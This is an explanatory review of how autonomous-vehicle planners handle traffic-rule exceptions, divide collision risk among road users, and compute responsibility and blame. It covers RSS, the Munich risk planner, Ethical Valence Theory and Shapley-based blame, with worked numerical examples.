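Experts who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Those who wanted it to overtake also cited safety, but gave a wider range of reasons. A car that follows a cyclist for a long time can make the cyclist nervous, frustrate the drivers behind and disrupt traffic in ways that cause new risks. One expert added that disrupted traffic produces more emissions. One expert had said earlier in the interview that a car should follow the rules even where moral guidance is unclear, but favoured overtaking in this case.

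They accepted rule-breaking only if the opposite lane was clear and the cyclist had enough room. Suryana and colleagues derive a three-part principle from the interviews: the safety of the most vulnerable road users always comes first, obeying the law is the default, and a departure from the law must serve the public and not just the people in the car. The results of the ranking exercise are consistent with this principle. Seventeen experts took part, and one declined, saying that legal and safety obligations should decide the matter.

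| Whose interests | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Policymaker | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Passenger | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The exercise was likely to favour the cyclist, because it set a safe buffer against getting to the office on time. It also does not settle whether to overtake. A car can respect the cyclist's buffer by hanging back or by passing with plenty of room, so the conflict is between obeying the line and avoiding delay, as with the van. Here the third part of the principle does add something, because it implies that a rulebook should contain two rules about delay. Delay to other people could outweigh the line, while the passenger's own delay would rank below it. Read strictly, though, that would leave a lone passenger behind a broken-down van for ever if nobody else was on the road, so there also needs to be some limit on how long the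 passenger must wait.

The scenario leaves out limited visibility. Road authorities often paint double lines where drivers cannot see far enough ahead, so an opposite lane that looks empty may not be clear. Suryana and colleagues' condition that safety must be fully maintained covers this in principle, but to meet it the car has to determine how far ahead its sensors can detect traffic and treat the double line as a warning that oncoming vehicles may be hidden.

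The study is also limited by its sample of 18 experts from Western countries, many of whom imagined a human who could take the wheel. The interviewer asked what would happen, so experts discussed what should happen only when they volunteered an opinion. The findings are useful as a list of considerations and as evidence that specialists do not regard traffic law as absolute, but they do not justify any particular setting in a planner.

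### Predictability

Several of the same experts raised the main objection to letting cars break rules, which is that people rely on traffic rules to know what to expect. If a car's software can break the rules for a good enough reason, other people can no longer rely on them when they deal with that car, and they cannot check why it made an exception. The legal expert thought that strict compliance avoids ambiguity because the rules are a widely accepted basis for deciding what to do. Gerdes and Thornton, who favour flexibility, admit that the idea of programming a machine to systematically bend the law is unsettling. A badly written exception is also worse than one driver's misjudgment because a whole fleet would repeat the mistake in every city it serves.

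The reply, as in the earlier point about coordination, is that people expect certain exceptions, so a predictable car has to make them too. A driver who sits behind a parked van for ten minutes surprises other road users and tempts the drivers behind into risky overtaking. Software has an advantage over human drivers because every car in a fleet can apply the same exception and the company can publish it. The car can also use its indicators and lane position to show what it is about to do. Constant and colleagues suggest adding a coloured roof light to show how confident the car is in its plan.

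The reply works well for the van but less well for other rules. An oncoming driver can see the van and guess what the car will do, and the car crosses the line only when nobody is close enough to depend on it staying in its lane. But drivers with a green light enter a junction without checking every side road because they trust cross traffic to stop, and a car facing the red light may be unable to see all of them. The same problem arises with one-way streets and solid lines before a bend. A planner could account for this by making the penalty for breaking a rule depend on who may be relying on that rule where the car can't see them. Crossing the solid line beside the van would then carry a small penalty on a straight, empty road, but the line would be close to a hard constraint just before the brow of a hill.

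## Dividing risk among road users

In the example of the parked van, giving the cyclist enough room only delayed the car. In other cases it makes somebody else less safe. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) describes a car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right endangers the cyclist, while moving left endangers the passenger, because a truck would damage the car far more than a bicycle would. A car that keeps to the middle still divides the danger between them, even if nobody considered how to divide it.

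### Turning risk into a number

Planners that handle such cases usually define a person's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to that person:

R = p × H.

The probability comes from the prediction stage, where a neural network forecasts a spread of likely positions for the cyclist at each moment. The planner then calculates how much of that spread the car would overlap.

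Harm is harder to estimate. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from how abruptly a crash would change each party's speed. If A and B collide, the change for A is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × closing speed,

where m is mass. Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, at a closing speed of 32 km/h. The cyclist's speed changes by 30 km/h and the car's by 2 km/h. If the car hit a 15,000 kg truck at the same closing speed, its own speed would change by about 29 km/h.

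A curve fitted to US crash records then converts the change in speed into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)).

The c terms are fitted coefficients, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is struck. H is near 0 for a gentle bump, rises steeply at moderate speeds and levels off near 1. It has one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. H is scaled to the probability of at least a serious injury, so R is roughly the chance that the person will be seriously hurt. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid ranking death against lifelong disability, and they leave out property damage.

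A planned path lasts several seconds, and the risk changes from moment to moment. One method uses the highest value as the risk of the whole path. This keeps the calculation simple, but it means that driving beside a cyclist for ten seconds counts as no riskier than doing so for one second.

The planner now has a separate risk for each person. Many planners never calculate one. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, review methods for coping with events such as a sensor failure or another driver cutting in. They write the general problem as minimising a cost while keeping

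P(the car stays within its safety limits) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is a risk tolerance that the user chooses. If ε is 0.001, the condition holds whether the remaining one-in-a-thousand chance of failure threatens the passenger or a child on the kerb. A planner could even move danger from one to the other without breaking it.

### One choice under three rules

Suppose a car must either brake in its lane, which puts a pedestrian at high risk, or swerve, which puts a cyclist and the car's passenger at moderate risk. These risk levels are invented and far higher than in ordinary driving.

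| | Passenger | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Total | Highest | Total, outsiders doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

A rule that minimises total risk picks A. It gives everyone's safety equal weight but takes no account of the fact that one person bears nearly all the danger. A rule that minimises the highest individual risk picks B. It protects the person who is worst off, but sometimes with absurd results. For example, it would raise ten people's risk from 0.01 to 0.19 to lower one person's from 0.21 to 0.20.

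The last column doubles the weight of people outside the car because they gain nothing from the trip and have no car body to protect them. B also wins with this weighting. For any weight w given to people outside the car, B wins when 0.05 + 0.30w > 0.20 + 0.20w, that is, when w > 1.5.

The second and third rules both select B here, but for different reasons. If the cyclist's risk under B were 0.25, the second rule would still select B because its maximum risk would be lower, but the third would switch to A because B's doubled total would be 0.70.

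### Claims, valences and profiles

Evans and colleagues build their planner on Ethical Valence Theory, which treats every road user as having a claim on how the car behaves. A claim is stronger if the person is likely to be hurt more badly, so a pedestrian's claim may outweigh the passenger's. The car should satisfy as many claims as it can and respond to each in proportion to its strength. The idea comes partly from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which Evans and colleagues favour over utilitarianism because it leaves room for partiality. For instance, a passenger who owns or rents the car may feel entitled to some extra protection.

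A *valence* is a weight added to a claim to reflect what the public finds acceptable. It can depend on the type of road user, age group or gender. A *moral profile* is the rule that settles conflicts between the weighted claims. One profile, the risk-averse altruist, protects the person with the highest valence unless this would risk severely injuring the passenger.

To put this into software, they modify a planner that gave every collision the same fixed penalty, regardless of who was hit. The planner scores each possible step with a reward. With slightly simplified symbols, the new version is

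reward = s_perf + s_traf + Σ wᵢ sᵢ, if there is no collision

reward = wᵢ c_col, if the car hits road user i.

Here s_perf scores progress and lane keeping, and s_traf scores compliance with the traffic code. The term sᵢ is a penalty for closing in on road user i that grows as the car's path and i's converge. The weight wᵢ reflects i's valence relative to that of the passengers, and c_col is a large penalty for a collision.

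Suppose that passing a cyclist at a certain distance gives a car 3 points for progress and a closing-in penalty of 2. If the penalty has a weight of 1, the car gains a point by passing. If the weight is 2, the penalty becomes 4 and the car loses a point, so it would do better to slow down or leave a wider gap.

The valences therefore affect ordinary driving as well as emergencies. This improves on the paper's philosophical half, which leaves ordinary driving to structural ethics, but it also means that a badly chosen valence would affect every trip.

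Engineers would first fit the ethical weights to selected dilemmas, then estimate the other weights from driving data. They could repeat the two steps so that the weights for progress and comfort don't cancel out the ethical ones. The valences would come from studies of what the public accepts.

#### When every action ends in a collision

If the planner predicts that all its options lead to a collision, it ignores progress and closeness and considers only harm. The harm to person k is

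hₖ = cₖ × (change in speed),

where cₖ measures how vulnerable that kind of road user is. The planner averages this over the possible outcomes of an action, weighted by their probabilities, to get the person's expected harm. A moral profile then chooses the action. Evans and colleagues give three versions.

Under the contractarian version, which draws on John Rawls's theory of justice, the car must keep following the traffic code. It must not endanger people who had no part in the situation, so it may never drive onto the pavement. Within those limits, it minimises the largest expected harm, provided everyone else stays below a danger threshold.

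These conditions can matter more than the principle behind them. Suppose the risks in the worked example are expected harms with equal valences. If the threshold is 0.25, the car picks B, as it would under the simple maximum rule. If the threshold is 0.15, the car picks A, because B leaves a second person above the threshold and A does not. The car also has to pick A if the cyclist is on a separate path and had nothing to do with the emergency. Evans and colleagues admit that setting the threshold would take detailed crash data, most of which is privately held.

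The condition that a car must follow the traffic code is too strict. The argument for it is that people use the code to settle conflicting claims in normal driving, so anyone hurt by a car that abandoned the code could complain of unfairness. But read literally, the condition would stop a car from crossing a solid line to hit a hedge instead of a pedestrian.

The utilitarian version minimises Σ wₖhₖ, the weighted total of expected harm. The egalitarian version multiplies each term by a measure of disparity, which is meant to keep the car from sacrificing one person for the rest. But if engineers measure disparity between people, an action that gives everyone the same severe injury scores zero and so ranks above an action that bruises one person and leaves the others unhurt. Adding the disparity to the total harm, instead of multiplying by it, would avoid this.

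### The Munich planner

Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich combine several principles in one planner. It calculates everyone's risk on each candidate path, groups the paths by validity, and picks the best-scoring path from the most valid group available.

One condition for a valid path is that its risk not exceed a set maximum. In the paper's illustration, overtaking a group of cyclists exceeds this limit, so the car stays behind them. The car may exceed the limit only if it has no valid path, and it then chooses a path without considering comfort or progress. The paper doesn't propose a value for the limit, which would need to be very low. At a risk of one in a million per pass, the imaginary fleet described earlier would seriously hurt about 18 cyclists a year.

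Among valid paths, the planner adds costs for comfort and progress to a risk cost:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R.

- J_B, the "Bayes" term, is the average risk per person.
- J_E, for equality, is the average difference in risk between pairs of people.
- J_M, for the worst-off, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- J_R, for responsibility, is a discount on the risk of people who helped to cause the danger.

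In the three-person worked example, J_B is 0.117 for A and 0.133 for B, while J_E is 0.200 for A and 0.133 for B. With equal weights, B is the better choice on these two terms combined because it spreads the risk more evenly.

The third term can reverse this because it uses harm rather than risk. Suppose the pedestrian's 0.30 is a 60% chance of a collision with harm 0.5, and the cyclist's 0.20 is a 25% chance of a collision with harm 0.8. The passenger would suffer less harm than either. The greatest possible harm is then 0.5 under A and 0.8 under B. If γ is 1, adding this term gives totals of 0.82 for A and 1.07 for B, so the planner picks A. "Protect the worst-off" can therefore mean protecting the person at greatest risk or protecting the person who would be hurt most in a collision.

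The example also shows that equal weights don't give the terms equal influence. In ordinary driving, collision probabilities are tiny, so J_B and J_E are tiny too. J_M ignores probability and would be far larger than both if the power γ didn't shrink it. This makes γ an ethical setting as important as the weights.

The equality term is open to what philosophers call the levelling-down objection. Suppose one path gives two people risks of 0.10 and 0.20. The average is 0.15 and the difference is 0.10, so with equal weights the total is 0.25. Another path gives both people a risk of 0.21, so the difference is zero and the total is 0.21. If the other costs are the same, the planner picks the second path, although it is more dangerous for both people. A lower weight for equality would prevent this, and with two people, any w_E below half of w_B is enough.

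The formula for responsibility has a different problem. It sums rᵢRᵢ, where rᵢ is person i's share of responsibility, from 0 up to but not including 1. The shared weight w_B is supposed to ensure that the planner never gains by endangering a responsible person. But as printed, J_B divides by the number of people and J_R does not. With four people in the scene, the risk to someone whose r is 0.5 is counted at 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so the first and last terms reward the planner for increasing that risk. Dividing J_R by the number of people as well would fix this.

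#### What the simulations showed

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some were recordings of real traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. They compared an ethical version, which used equal weights, with a selfish version that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard version that ignored risk.

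Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison used the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish versions, which both considered risk, lowered it for everyone. The car's own risk was about the same with both, but the ethical version significantly lowered the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Vulnerable road users still faced more risk than the people in the car, because a collision would hurt them more.

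The simulated crashes give weaker support, because overall harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish versions. The paper attributes this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes, which may be right. But the main result then depends on that same model's risk estimates, which the planner was built to minimise. The simulated road users also never reacted to the car, so the tests left out the responsibility term.

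### Successors from 2025 and 2026

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses the first three terms of the Munich cost function to train a driving system, EthicAR, by reinforcement learning. EthicAR earns rewards for speed and progress while keeping the expected total of its ethical costs below a limit η. Engineers decide how much risk to allow by setting η, and the training process adjusts the penalty for ethical cost, raising it whenever the total exceeds the limit.

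Dangerous moments are rare in recordings of normal traffic, so the training replays them more often. Li and Okhrin trained on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's public dataset and tested on 75 others. With the strictest limit, the average risks were:

| Cost used in training | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| The car's own risk | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |

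Considering risk at all produced the biggest improvement. Even the selfish version made others much safer, since a car that avoids being hit also avoids hitting people. The further gain from counting everyone's risk was small compared with the variation between scenarios (the standard deviation of risk to others was about 0.07 in both versions). Under the loosest limit, the selfish version was slightly safer for the car itself. When the researchers included the ethical cost in the reward, where speed could outweigh it, risk to others was 0.158.

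In one test scene, which resembles the cyclist case, the car is behind a cyclist on a two-lane road and the oncoming lane is congested. The system trained without a risk cost tried to overtake and left an uncomfortably small gap, while EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist. However, EthicAR was trained with unrealistically good information. The simulator gave it accurate positions for everyone nearby, and it calculated the risk to pedestrians and cyclists from the paths they later took, with some random noise added.

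Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that earlier planners calculate risk only from the self-driving car's point of view. Suppose the car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead. It has tracked the other vehicle throughout, so it calculates a low risk. But the other driver hasn't seen it coming and may be alarmed or start to change lanes.

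The Munich planner's harm formula gives a cyclist and a car very different values for the same crash, but the planner does not estimate how well other people can predict what the self-driving car will do. The criticism that it misses asymmetries between road users altogether is therefore only partly right.

One planner calculates the risk of a collision between the car and each other road user twice, once for the car and once for the other road user. It can minimise the car's own risk, other people's risk or the average of both. In 683 simulated scenarios, minimising the average instead of only the car's risk lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. Minimising only other people's risk had the worst overall result, because it put the car in so much danger.

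At a merge, the car sensibly accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger gap when they could not. But the researchers set the level of predictability by hand, because methods for estimating it are still at an early stage, and the simulated drivers again did not react. Averaging both sides is also a version of minimising the total, so in the worked example it would pick A and leave the pedestrian with nearly all the risk.

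### Who sets the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues say that the weights should come from a social consensus, and that countries or even individual users might choose different ones. Individual choice is hard to defend because it would let a car's owner shift risk onto people who have no say in the decision. In the worked example, an owner who lowered the weight of people outside the car from 2 to 1 would cut the passenger's risk from 0.20 to 0.05 and raise the pedestrian's from zero to 0.30.

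Manufacturers have a similar conflict of interest. Geisslinger cites research in which people agreed that cars should minimise overall risk but preferred cars that put their own safety first, which gives companies a reason to sell such cars. In a study by Krügel, participants were more generous and accepted some risk themselves to benefit others. This may be because Krügel's study presented risks instead of certain deaths, and a slightly higher risk is easier to accept than certain death.

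Geisslinger used a survey, the Ethical Vehicle Experiment, to obtain weights for the Munich planner. The method treats each answer as an inequality. If someone prefers one path to another, the weights must give the preferred path a lower weighted sum of risks, and enough answers narrow down the possible weights. This assumes that people compare paths by weighted sums. Someone who picks B in the worked example may give outsiders a weight above 1.5, or may want to keep the highest risk low. Only further questions, such as the version in which the cyclist's risk is 0.25, can show which explanation is right.

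Surveys omit some weights because they look like technical settings. Li and Okhrin say they treat all road users equally. Their ethical cost does, but their reward function deducts 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The higher penalty is a reasonable choice about whose safety counts for more.

### Age and sex

Geisslinger and colleagues exclude age, gender and quality of life from their planner, noting that this fits ethics committees' recommendations and the basic legal position in many countries. Evans and colleagues allow age and gender to affect valences, but insist that a valence should capture things like vulnerability, fairness and liability, not how popular someone is. They give the example of protecting the most vulnerable person unless this would kill a child.

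Age can affect a planner's decisions without giving anyone's life more weight. A child is more likely to run into the road, which affects p. A frail person is more likely to be seriously injured in the same collision, which affects H. A planner that accounts for both will give children and frail people more room. If designers then add a valence for age, they either count the same vulnerability twice or judge that some people's lives deserve more protection than others'. The second view has serious defenders, who argue that a child has more life to lose, but it needs a public justification that accounting for vulnerability does not.

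No such argument applies to sex. If men and women suffered different injuries in the same crash, the difference would again belong in H. A valence could then reflect only a public preference, such as the weak preference for sparing women in the Moral Machine, and Evans and colleagues want to keep that sort of popularity out.

Weighting by age would also make the car's choice depend on something it detects badly. Suppose children count double, everyone else counts once, and the pedestrian in the example is a child. The weighted total is then 0.65 for A and 0.40 for B, so the car picks B. If its software classifies the child as an adult, the total for A falls to 0.35 and the car picks A, endangering the child the weight was meant to protect.

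### Errors in the estimates

Even without personal traits, a small error in estimated risk can change the choice between A and B. If outsiders count double, B wins only while the pedestrian's estimated risk under A is above 0.275, so an estimate that is 10% too low is enough to produce the wrong choice. Minimising the highest risk is more robust here, because that rule picks B until the pedestrian's estimated risk under A falls below 0.20.

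Errors matter most when two options score almost the same, and the wrong choice then adds little to the total harm, but it still changes the pedestrian's risk from zero to 0.30. Errors that consistently favour one group would also add up across a fleet. The harm curves rest on averages from past crashes, and the Munich planner's probabilities include only uncertainty about where other people will move, not mistakes in detecting them.

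Missed detections are the most serious gap, because the planner's risk calculation leaves out anyone the sensors fail to detect, whichever rule it uses. Hölzer explains that children are harder to detect because they are smaller, and that training data may contain too few examples of some groups. Engineers can give rare cases more weight in training, but they may not notice the problem unless they measure performance separately by body size or skin tone. Some of the disadvantage will remain because it comes from the physics of the sensors, so Hölzer wants policymakers to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable. Earlier detection would probably help a child stepping out between parked cars more than a better rule for dividing risk would.

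### Whose ethics the car carries out

Unlike a car that only counts pedestrians, these planners respond to a person's vulnerability, to speed and, in the latest version, to whether other people can predict what the car will do. This is reason-responsiveness, and it has to happen while the car is driving, because only the car has information about how close the cyclist is. In this respect, the planners support the functional claim.

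However, the moral principles all come from the designers. The car can recalculate everyone's risk many times before it reaches the cyclist, but it can't conclude that equality has too much weight or that its danger threshold is unfair. Evans and colleagues accept this and place moral agency with the people who design and deploy the car. For dividing risk, this is mostly an advantage, because a regulator can inspect a weight of 2 and ask the company to defend it, and a community can change it for every car at once.

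The arrangement fails when the formula has no term for something that matters. Geisslinger and colleagues mention the difference between a pedestrian who runs into the road out of carelessness and one who is running for their life from a pursuer. Both may have broken the same traffic rule and have the same chance of being hit, so the planner would give them the same discount for responsibility. A human driver who saw the pursuer would not hold the second pedestrian responsible.

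## Calculating responsibility and blame

The Munich planner gives less weight to a pedestrian who helped to cause the danger. A car could apply similar reasoning to itself and work out, before it acts, what people could later blame it for. Human drivers do this constantly. Someone who slows down beside a row of parked vans may be thinking both of a child who could step out and of having to explain their speed to the child's parents. Software can imitate this foresight by following rules that settle in advance who would be responsible for a crash, or by estimating how much a different action would lower the chance of harm. It is less clear whether such calculations make a car drive any better.

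### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known rules of this kind are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed them in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) while working at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They accept that no car can guarantee to avoid every crash, because a car in the middle of a busy motorway can do nothing if the cars on both sides close in on it. They aim for a car that never causes a crash and allows for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They present RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

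Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also wanted an alternative to proving safety by counting miles. US drivers have about one fatal crash per million hours, so at 30 mph a car would need more than 30 million miles to show that it was as safe as a human driver, and 30 billion to show that it was a thousand times safer. Waymo has driven 200 million miles, which is well past the first figure but far short of the second. They add that the count would have to restart whenever engineers changed the planner.

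RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Do not run into the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you the right of way, and do not take it.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

To apply them, the car calculates two safe distances from every other vehicle, one along the road and one across it. A situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short, because cars in the same lane are always close sideways and cars side by side are always close lengthwise. The *proper response*, which is what each driver must then do, depends on which distance became too short last. If the cars were in line and the gap between them became too short, the rear car must brake. If they were side by side and one drifted toward the other, that car must stop drifting. A driver who does not make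 the proper response is responsible for the crash that follows.

At junctions, the proper response depends only partly on who has priority. A driver with a green light must still brake, if there is enough room, for a car stuck in the junction after its light has turned red.

### The safe following distance

The rule about the car in front shows how this works in detail. Suppose the front car brakes suddenly. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is still speeding up during that moment. It then brakes until it stops. The smallest safe gap is

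d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f,

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the hardest that the rear car might accelerate during it. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b_r, and b_f is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s², and the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time. The rear car covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s before it brakes. The front car needs 25 metres to stop. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 metres, so the safe gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs another 38.5 metres and the gap falls to about 24.

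The longer gap lets the rear car brake gently and leaves a margin if the road is slippery. With the shorter gap, a lane of 5-metre cars all keeping exactly the minimum distance would carry about 2,500 cars an hour instead of 1,500. But a car that relies on braking at 6 m/s² and manages only 4 on a wet road would hit the stopped car in front at about 45 km/h. Choosing b_r is therefore a moral decision, even though b_r looks like a fact about brakes, because it determines how much danger the people in front should bear to save everyone else some time.

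The value of b_f also determines who is responsible. While the rear car is too close, RSS forbids the front car to brake harder than b_f. Suppose a driver brakes at 9 m/s² to avoid a child, and a car 43 metres behind brakes at 4 m/s², as the formula expects. The rear car hits the front one at about 17 km/h, and the basic rule holds the driver who braked for the child responsible. Under the fifth rule, however, the rear car must brake harder if that would prevent the crash. Raising b_f to 10 m/s² would protect the driver in front, but it would lengthen the gap to 48 metres. If engineers assumed the front car could stop instantly, the gap would be 68 metres, and normal traffic would be impossible.

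Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set these values, and that the values could differ for human drivers and for icy roads. Leaving the choice to each company would be worse, because a low b_f makes a company's cars quicker and shifts responsibility onto the drivers in front of them. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a later introduction to the model, Hasuo (2022) quotes sample values that give a gap of about 34 metres at the same speed.

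### What the no-collision proof assumes

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all road users follow the rules, nobody ever collides. For two cars in one lane, the proof runs roughly like this:

1. Before the rear car can hit the front car, the gap must first become shorter than the safe distance.
2. At the moment it does, the gap is still just long enough for the rear car to stop in time, because that is how the formula defines it.
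3. The rear car makes the proper response, so either the gap becomes safe again or the car stops without touching the one in front.
4. From there the same argument applies again, for as long as the two cars are on the road.

The proof extends to many cars because the car deals with each of the others separately. Each one limits how fast the car may accelerate, and if the car obeys the strictest limit, it obeys them all. As Hasuo explains, the great advantage is that a question about the future becomes a condition the car can check now.

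The proof assumes that no front car brakes harder than b_f and that the rear car's brakes work as well as expected. It also assumes accurate information about where everyone is, and a car cannot calculate a safe distance from a cyclist it has not detected. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensor errors in a separate part of their model. Hasuo adds that engineers need a proved rule for each of a huge number of types of situation, and that a complete set did not exist in 2022.

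Drivers break the rules every day, so we can't assume that everyone follows them. Without that assumption, we can conclude only that if two cars collide in plain view of each other, at least one of them broke a rule. Hasuo concludes that a car that respects the rules is not responsible for any accident, and points out that this would relieve manufacturers of a large and uncertain liability. A court might disagree. The conclusion also gives companies a reason to prefer this definition of responsibility, whether or not it is the best one.

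### Measuring blameworthiness

RSS divides conduct into proper and improper, but blame usually comes in degrees. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1. They compare what an agent did, a, with something else it could have done, a′, and ask how much less likely the bad outcome φ would have been:

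δ = max(0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′)).

This can't be the whole story. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, then δ is 1, but few people would blame Bob for Tom's death. So they discount δ by the extra cost of the alternative:

blameworthiness of a relative to a′ = δ × (N − extra cost of a′) / N.

The extra cost is zero if a′ costs no more than a. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and it determines how much cost excuses the agent. If N is large, cost is hardly an excuse. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value across all the alternatives.

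Suppose a car is about to pass 200 metres of parked cars, and a child might step out. The risks below are invented, and the cost is the seconds lost compared with driving at 50 km/h. Risk and blameworthiness are both in millionths.

| Speed | Chance of hitting a child (per million passes) | Seconds lost | Blameworthiness, N = 100 | Blameworthiness, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 5 | 0 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
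| 30 km/h | 1 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 10 km/h | 0.2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

If the car is travelling at 50 km/h and N is 100, slowing to 30 km/h would lower the risk by 4 and add 10 seconds, which gives a degree of blame of 4 × 90/100 = 3.6. Slowing to 10 km/h would lower the risk by 4.8, but the longer delay reduces this to 4.8 × 42/100, or about 2.0. The car is therefore mainly to blame for not slowing to 30 km/h. If N is 1,000, the delay has little effect, and the car is mainly to blame for not slowing to 10 km/h.

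At 10 km/h the blameworthiness is zero for any N, because no available option is safer. Cost reduces the blameworthiness of the faster options, but never to zero. A planner that minimised blameworthiness would therefore pass every row of parked cars at 10 km/h. To make the measure usable, designers would have to set a tolerable level of blame. With a limit of 0.5 millionths, the car could drive at 30 km/h if N were 100 but not if N were 1,000.

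These figures are useful for comparing options but not for judging a crash afterwards. If a car doing 50 km/h killed a child, nobody would say it deserved only 3.6 millionths of the possible blame. The number is tiny because the calculation uses the probability before the car acted, when a child was very unlikely to step out.

The degree of blame also depends on whose probabilities go into the formula. If a drunk driver believes that a crash is unlikely, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would instead use the probability that the driver should have believed. The same goes for a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug. By this standard, bad software does not excuse a car's low estimate of risk. If a company trained its prediction network on too few examples of children, the car might calculate a low risk and therefore a low degree of blame, even though the company should have known better.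 The car cannot correct this by itself because it does not have the better estimate.

The definition applies to one outcome at a time. If braking for the child makes a rear-end crash more likely, the car gets one degree of blame for the child and another for the driver behind, and the definition does not specify how to weigh the two against each other. A planner would still need a rule for dividing risk, like the one the Munich planner uses.

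Calculating blame while driving also takes a lot of computation. In *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (Hammond and Belle, 2018), the calculation time doubles, in the worst case, with each yes-or-no variable added to the model. Twenty variables allow about a million combinations and forty about a trillion, although the method saves time by skipping the impossible ones. The method learns probabilities and utilities from data rather than from an expert. It assumes that the higher a decision's utility, the more likely people are to make it. If it learned from drivers who speed past parked cars, it would learn utilities that make the time saved worth the risk. Hammond and Belle compared their system with human judgement on lung cancer staging, managing a team and trolley problems, but not on driving.

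### Blame shared between road users

Many crashes happen because two people each did something slightly wrong, and the definition handles these badly. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow street and will scrape each other unless both pull in. Neither driver could have prevented the scrape by pulling in alone, so δ is zero for both and neither is to blame under the definition.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, solve this by first measuring the blameworthiness of the group. They ask how much the group could have lowered the chance of the outcome by coordinating, and discount this by what coordination would have cost. They then divide the result using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint gain. For person j in a group of n, the share is

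Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [g(S) − g(S without j)],

where the sum runs over every subgroup S that includes j, and g(S) is the blameworthiness of that subgroup. In words, it is the average difference that j makes when people join the group one by one in random order. If the two drivers together could have lowered the chance of a scrape by 0.9 at no cost, and neither could have done anything alone, each gets 0.45.

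The Shapley value is the only method of dividing a group's blame among its members that satisfies three conditions. The individual shares must add up to the group's blame, people's names must not affect their shares, and someone who contributes more to the blame of every subgroup must not get a smaller share. A member's blame can still rise when the group's blame falls. In one example, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill that everyone wanted, and a member who voted no has a degree of blame of 0.073. If she had believed that putting pressure on colleagues was less effective, the group's blame would fall from 0.390 to 0.317, but hers would rise to 0.079 because her own vote would matter more.

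Blame on the road also depends on how hard it is to coordinate. Two robotaxis from one company could agree by radio which should pull in, so they would share a lot of blame for a scrape. A robotaxi and a human driver can communicate only through lights and lane position, so they would share less.

A more serious problem arises because driving is a long series of decisions. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, show that under the Shapley value an agent can get more blame for acting better. In an invented example of how this happens, the other driver at a junction can be careless or attentive, and a self-driving car can be assertive or defensive. The table scores the overall result from 0 to 10.

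| Self-driving car | Other driver careless | Other driver attentive |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 4 | 10 |
| Defensive | 6 | 7 |

The other driver is in fact careless, so the defensive car gets the better result. But the Shapley value also depends on what would have happened if the other driver had been attentive. The assertive car falls 2 points short of its best option against a careless driver and 0 short against an attentive one, so its blame is the average, 1. The defensive car falls 0 points short against a careless driver but 3 short against an attentive one, so its blame is 1.5. A car trained to minimise its share of blame would therefore be assertive, which would make the actual result worse.

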